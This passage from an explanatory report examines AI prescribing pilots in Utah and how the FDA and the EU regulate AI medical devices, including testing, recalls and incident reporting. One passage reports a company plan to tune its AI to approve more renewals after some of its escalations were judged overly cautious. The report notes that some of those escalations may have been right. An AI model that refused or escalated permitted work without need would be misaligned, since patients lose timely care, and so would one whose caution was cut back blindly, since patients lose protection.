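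This would count as a success in the pilot. The agreement rate would be about 91% whether 0, 20 or 100 of every 1,000 recommended renewals had a hidden problem like this, because the physicians would approve those renewals about as often as the rest. The rate can show whether the AI draws sensible conclusions from a patient's answers, but not whether it asked the right questions or got true answers.

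A second physician reviewed the 9% of cases in which the first wanted more information, and in most of them thought it unnecessary. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of cases. But a second opinion given only after a disagreement can only raise the approval figure. And if the first physician wanted a kidney test, a second physician can't settle whether the patient needed one without the result.

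The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review, which will be more useful if its reviewers can see patients' full records or contact the original prescribers. Doctronic also has a language model judge every conversation, but if the model reads only the conversation, it lacks the same information the physicians lacked.

The results could make the system less safe if the company uses them carelessly. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more renewals after physicians found some escalations overly cautious. Some of those escalations may have been right for reasons that neither the AI nor the physician could see. The state's policy office says it welcomes caution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

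### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after its launch. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new interactions, and whether the drug still works. They said patients who skip these checks may stay on outdated treatment for years.

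The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It added that the drug list was limited and that the AI was required to escalate complex or conflicting cases, and it invited the board to examine the pilot's data.

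This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because no renewal was going out without a physician's approval. It was a weaker answer to the board's main worry, since the pilot is meant to end that requirement. The board's account of refills also has a weakness, because it describes how physicians should handle them, which is not necessarily how they do. The policy office's memorandum says that covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, but that national data on this are limited.

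ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, and it dropped two drugs from the list.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI issues new acne prescriptions. The company Nolla Health began the pilot on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history. The AI scores the acne, picks one of eight creams, gels or other topical treatments, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

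The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne. It doesn't cover pills or severe acne, and it excludes patients who are pregnant or have weak immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. A face scan can't establish pregnancy or a weak immune system, so those exclusions depend largely on honest and accurate answers to the questionnaire. HealthDay and Cybernews mention no separate identity check. The scan shows the face the AI is assessing, but it doesn't confirm the patient's name or age unless the app compares it with an identity document.

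Both companies plan to reduce review in stages:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |
| Drugs on the list | About 190 | 8 |
| Patients per drug in the first stage | About 1.3 | 12.5 |

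The table gives the terms of Doctronic's agreement, but accounts of the pilot differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports a first threshold of 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would be much stricter. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

The last row shows how little the first stage can reveal about most of Doctronic's drugs. Patients can renew more than one drug, but most requests will be for common ones, so physicians may never see a renewal of some of the others before the AI starts issuing renewals alone. Nolla's first stage is shorter but tests each drug more.

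Nolla's mistakes should also do less harm. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients report their progress every week. Zaid Fadul, the company's medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who don't improve go to a clinician. The weekly reports provide information that nobody had when the AI chose the treatment, so they can reveal mistakes that a review of the original answers would miss. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's figure of more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, but this figure has the same limit as Doctronic's if the doctors saw only what the AI saw.

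A third company, August AI, plans to renew prescriptions for stable adults. Its system verifies the patient's identity and then compares each request with pharmacy data, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot will have outside evaluation and better links to health records, which address two of the main weaknesses of Doctronic's pilot.

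### The case for letting the AI decide

The strongest reason to remove the physician is that many patients can't easily see one. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports Nolla's statement that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist.

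Patients who can't get a refill may stop taking a drug they need. The policy office's memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, which would be about 37,500 deaths. But his figure includes patients who can't afford their drugs, and faster renewals won't help them much. It may also include patients who have trouble reaching a pharmacy. AI renewals could therefore prevent only some of these deaths, and nobody has measured how many. About three months into the pilot, the policy office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

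Human prescribing sets a low standard in some respects. In the NHS study described earlier, most patients needed a change to their medicines, though the researchers had deliberately included some with complex needs. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without contacting the prescriber. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines may well be more thorough than a tired doctor working through a queue of requests. But nothing in the pilot's data supports Oskowitz's much stronger claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

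The comparison with pharmacists has limits, as the memorandum acknowledges. Pharmacists can talk to patients face to face and may remember them. An emergency refill also supplies a patient until someone can reach the prescriber, while a series of 90-day renewals can replace the prescriber's check for much longer.

The American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards and continued physician oversight in a June letter to the medical board. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Both companies hope to expand. Pavelle wants to add injections such as GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, and Fadul hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13. The safety record of an acne cream for adults provides little evidence about the safety of either expansion.

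For many chronic drugs, a state can have both fast access and review. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets is often safer with another 30 days' supply than with none. The AI could issue that supply at once, and a clinician with access to the record could check the case before the next refill. This wouldn't suit every drug, since a month of the wrong blood thinner can be fatal, but it would use the clinician's time where review adds information.

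### When to reduce review

Regulators can't conclude from a short run without harm that a system is safe. If 250 patients receive renewals and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 120 in every 10,000 patients. After 1,250 patients without harm, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%. Both limits assume that someone would notice any harm.

Reviewing a sample of renewals later is also a weak safeguard for individual patients. If the AI makes 10 dangerous renewals in a month, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. The patient may already have taken the drug before the review. Sampling works better for finding a mistake that the AI makes repeatedly, provided the reviewer can recognise it.

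A better threshold would depend on the drug and on the evidence collected, rather than on the number of patients alone. Before a state lets a system issue a drug without prior review, it could require the company to:

- confirm the decisive facts, such as kidney function for apixaban, from the record or a recent test
- compare a random sample of approved renewals with patients' full records, and not only the cases in which a physician disagreed
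- test the AI with actors whose records contain a fact that should stop the renewal
- follow up patients after they have taken the drug

The company should also test its reviewers by planting a few unsafe recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Staff would have to remove the planted recommendations before they reached a pharmacy. If reviewers miss most of them, their agreement with the AI is poor evidence of safety, and review may be adding delay without much protection.

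A drug that fails these tests should stay under prior review even if other drugs move to the next stage. Full review should also resume when the company changes the model, adds a drug or admits a new group of patients, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

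## Approval, testing and incident reporting

Utah's pilots run under a temporary waiver of state rules. Most AI that reads scans in US hospitals is part of a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The manufacturer has to state the device's intended use, which can include the patients it is for, such as adults with a suspected stroke.

This statement limits what the manufacturer may market the device for, but it doesn't bind clinicians. As FDA explains, US law lets practitioners use a legally marketed device on a patient with any condition, even one the statement doesn't cover, which is called off-label use. A program cleared for adults may also analyse a six-year-old's scan and report a result, unless the manufacturer has built in an age check.

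### Ages on the label

Software can't check a patient's age against a limit that doesn't exist, and most labels don't give one. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the statements for 948 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024:

| How the statement describes age | Devices |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 565 (59.6%) |
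| In broad terms, such as "adult patients" or "all ages" | 224 (23.6%) |
| With one limit as a number, such as "18 years and older" | 134 (14.1%) |
| With both limits as numbers | 22 (2.3%) |
| As a narrow group, such as newborns | 3 (0.3%) |

A program could directly apply the limits in only 156 of these statements. Even "adult" is ambiguous, because the FDA's device centre counts everyone under 22 as a child, while its drug centre stops at 16. The labelling rules for devices don't require an age range.

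Only 42 devices were labelled for specific ages under 18, and another 102 were for all ages or mentioned children in general terms. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) found a similar total, 149 out of 876, and checked whether the manufacturers had reported testing these 149 devices on children. The test data included children for 28 devices (19%) and came only from adults for 22. The public documents didn't make this clear for the other 99, so the share tested on children could be anywhere from 19% to 85%.

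Testing matters because a device that works on adults can fail badly on children. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) describes an algorithm for evaluating thyroid lumps that was developed on adults. In children it had a specificity of 36%, so it wrongly flagged 64 of every 100 harmless lumps.

Zapotoczny and colleagues want the FDA to record age limits in structured data fields. Software could then compare them with the birth date in an image's header. The software should warn the clinician rather than block the scan, since children's hospitals often have no device labelled for their patients. A warning would prevent accidental use while still letting doctors use the device deliberately.

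### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in the middle one. They usually come to market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Zapotoczny and colleagues give the numbers for 952 AI devices:

| Route | Used for | AI devices | Median review |
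|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to an existing one | 925 | 134 days |
| De novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | 23 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | 4 | 349 days |

The 510(k) route doesn't require a trial that follows patients forward in time. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the route also lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If nobody tested the original device on children, a manufacturer can show that a new device is equivalent to the original without testing the new one on children either.

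A manufacturer can also change an AI device after its review. Under a 2022 law, it can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will assess them. Changes that fit the plan don't need a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospitals therefore can't assume that their software is unchanged since they tested it.

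Some devices can now reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a scheme in which manufacturers collect data while patients in a Medicare programme use their devices for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The FDA can agree not to enforce some of its rules, possibly including those on informed consent. The scheme excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. But a device that is harmless for most patients can still be dangerous for one it wasn't built for, so the data should include the patients who had to stop using it.

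### Decision support that avoids review

Since 2016, US law has excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA, where they both work, now applies the law. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from a monitor or similar data.
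2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives a professional recommendations, not a specific instruction or diagnosis.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Small differences in what the software does can change the result:

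| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Identifies patients who fit the approved label of a chemotherapy drug | Not a device |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device, because the decision is urgent |
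| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends one diagnosis | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | Regulated device |
| Sounds an alarm for possible sepsis | Regulated device |

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without first asking for public comment. Some critics of the previous version of the guidance argued that its conditions went beyond the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

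Covington also notes that the guidance doesn't define how to judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. This is a problem for contextual errors, because what is appropriate depends on the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The example doesn't mention allergies, pregnancy or kidney function, any of which could make a different drug the right choice.

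The exemption relies on the professional to notice such gaps. To help, the FDA recommends that the software list the information it requires and show what is known and unknown about the patient. A doctor who sees "kidney function: unknown" next to a recommendation has a reason to order a test. But the display can't reveal that a result came from someone else's blood.

An AI agent that places orders without waiting for a professional would probably fail the third and fourth conditions. If it only drafts an order for a doctor to sign, its maker has a better case for exemption.

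### General chatbots

The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. Whether a chatbot is a device depends on its intended use, so a general chatbot probably doesn't become one just because someone asks it about ibuprofen.

A chatbot made for health questions is harder to classify. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, so the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. The argument is strong if people use the product for diagnosis and its maker expects them to. But a maker can say that its product only gives general information, and US law also excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it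 encourages a healthy lifestyle without treating or diagnosing disease.

Treating such a chatbot as a device would raise another problem, because a 510(k) application compares the new device with an older one that has the same intended use, and a chatbot may get questions about any patient and any disease. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device by June 2026. The Service mentions a proposal to regulate these systems more like health care providers than like devices.

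In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper that considers a similar approach. A manufacturer would first test its system on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, a process loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and assessed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the paper lists unclear limits on intended use among the risks of generative AI. Under the approach in the paper, FDA would judge a system's risk by what the system does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

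Benchmarks modelled on medical exams would miss many contextual errors unless the FDA also required cases with a missing fact or another patient's results. For now the paper changes nothing, since FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

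### The gap for animals

US law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose or treat disease "in man or other animals", so software that reads dogs' X-rays can be a device too. But the FDA's requirements are much weaker for animals:

| Requirement | Device for people | Device for animals |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | Usually, for moderate and high risk | No |
| Registration of the manufacturer | Yes | No, if it makes only animal devices |
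| Reports of harm to the FDA | Required | Voluntary |
| FDA action against a mislabelled product | Possible | Possible |

The FDA reviews animal drugs before sale. A company needs approval to sell a new painkiller for cats, but not to sell software that calculates the dose. The FDA can act if the software turns out to be unsafe, but it may never hear about the problem because the manufacturer doesn't have to report it.

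Vets may also use human devices on animals. The FDA encourages them to consider this carefully and warns that animal devices may have less well-developed labels than animal drugs. A vet may find no official document on whether an X-ray program works on rabbits.

Full review could make these products too expensive for a small market. Registration and mandatory reporting would cost much less, and would at least show which products exist and what problems their makers know about.

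### The European Union

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems to those in existing device law. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties. According to IntuitionLabs, systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems covered by Annex I, which lists laws on products such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

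The date for AI in medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* gives the same date and notes that machinery, unlike medical devices, got an exemption from the Act's direct requirements. Sources differ on the original date. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* gives August 2027, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives August 2026. DLA Piper's date matches the original Act, so the delay is one year.

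One of the postponed duties, in Article 26 of the Act, will require hospitals and other users to follow the instructions that come with a high-risk system. This could restrict off-label use more than US law does.

The duties in their current form may never apply to medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal to move medical devices to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. Existing EU device law would still apply to them, as it does during the delay.

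### What a hospital should test before use

Approval doesn't establish how well a device will work on a particular hospital's patients, and published studies often don't either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at 43 recalled AI devices and found reported clinical performance studies for 13 of them. Only two of those studies gave separate results by age. In *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association advises health care leaders to pay closer attention to such gaps.

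A hospital can first ask the manufacturer which patients were in the test data, which inputs the system needs, and what the system does when an input is missing. It can then run the system on its own patients without showing the results to clinicians, and compare the output with the confirmed diagnoses.

The hospital should separate the results by age and other important characteristics, because an overall score can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose a program has a specificity of 90% in adults and 36% in children, and 5% of the patients without the disease are children. Its overall specificity would be 87%, close to the adult figure. Testing the program on just 20 children without the disease would reveal the problem, because it would wrongly flag about 13 of them.

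Ordinary cases may not include the rare mistakes that matter most, so staff also need to create some. They should do this in a test copy of the record system, so that no order reaches a real patient:

| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched identity | A son's request with his father's scan or blood result | The system stops and shows which details differ |
| Empty field | No weight, or no kidney result | The system asks for the value or passes the case to a person |
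| Patient outside the intended population | A child's scan, or a dog's X-ray, in software for adults | The system warns or refuses before showing a result |

The test should use the hospital's own connection between the patient record and the AI system. The system may handle an empty weight field correctly in the manufacturer's demonstration but fail at the hospital because the connecting software turns the empty field into a zero.

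A short run without failures proves little, as with the first 250 patients in Utah. A system that catches all 60 mismatched identities in a test could still miss up to about 5% of mismatches in use. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch about 300 without a miss. A short program can generate hundreds of mismatches by swapping record numbers. Staff should also include cases with the correct identity, or a system that stops every case would get a perfect score.

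Small hospitals may not have the staff to repeat these tests after every update to the model or the record system, but they could share test cases with others that use the same product.

### Recalls

Recalls provide some evidence of how devices fail after approval. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them (6.3%). They counted a recall once for each device it covered.

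Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance. This share is partly due to the number of new devices on the list, which haven't been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Lee and colleagues' estimates account for this and still suggest that problems tend to appear early. By these estimates, an AI device's risk of a first recall was 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two, and about 0.9% a year in the two after that.

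Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Better testing may have prevented some recalls, but the study can't prove this, because the devices may have differed in other ways. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to find a fault.

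Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events. The category doesn't show how many involved the wrong patient or a patient the device wasn't built for, and some of the faults may have had nothing to do with AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

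Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of incident reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common type of problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 of them. This could include using a device on the wrong kind of patient, but also many other mistakes. The search found no report or notice for 22 of the 43. Some reports may have been filed under another product name, but the databases clearly miss many problems.

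### Why incident reports can't give an error rate

An incident report describes what someone believes went wrong. A Reuters review of reported problems in February 2026 included an allegation that AI software had mislabelled fetal body parts. If the allegation is true, a doctor could measure the wrong part and misjudge how the baby is developing. But the allegation alone can't establish whether the cause was the AI, a poor image or something the user did.

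Reports also can't show how often a device fails, because their number depends on several things at once:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors that someone notices and reports

Two devices can have the same number of reports and very different error rates:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Errors | 1,000 | 100 |
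| Share noticed and reported | 2% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 20 |

Device B makes errors ten times as often as Device A, but nobody could tell this from the reports. A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from higher sales or from news coverage that prompts more people to report.

Contextual errors are especially likely to go unreported because the output looks plausible and the software appears to be working normally. Anyone who notices the mistake may blame the person who opened the wrong record. The automated searches described earlier showed that voluntary reports miss nearly all wrong-patient orders.

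In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors. Such a network could collect reports about software that the FDA doesn't regulate, including exempt decision support. It will have the same difficulty measuring how often errors occur, but a few detailed reports can be enough to reveal a new kind of failure, as when one mother's observation led to the discovery that hydroxyurea distorts glucose readings.

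A useful incident report includes the software version, the exact input and output, and any fact about the patient that the system lacked. The hospital should save these automatically, since the supplier may update the model before anyone investigates. To estimate how often the system fails, the hospital also needs to count every use and check a random sample of outputs against patients' full records, including cases where nobody noticed a problem.
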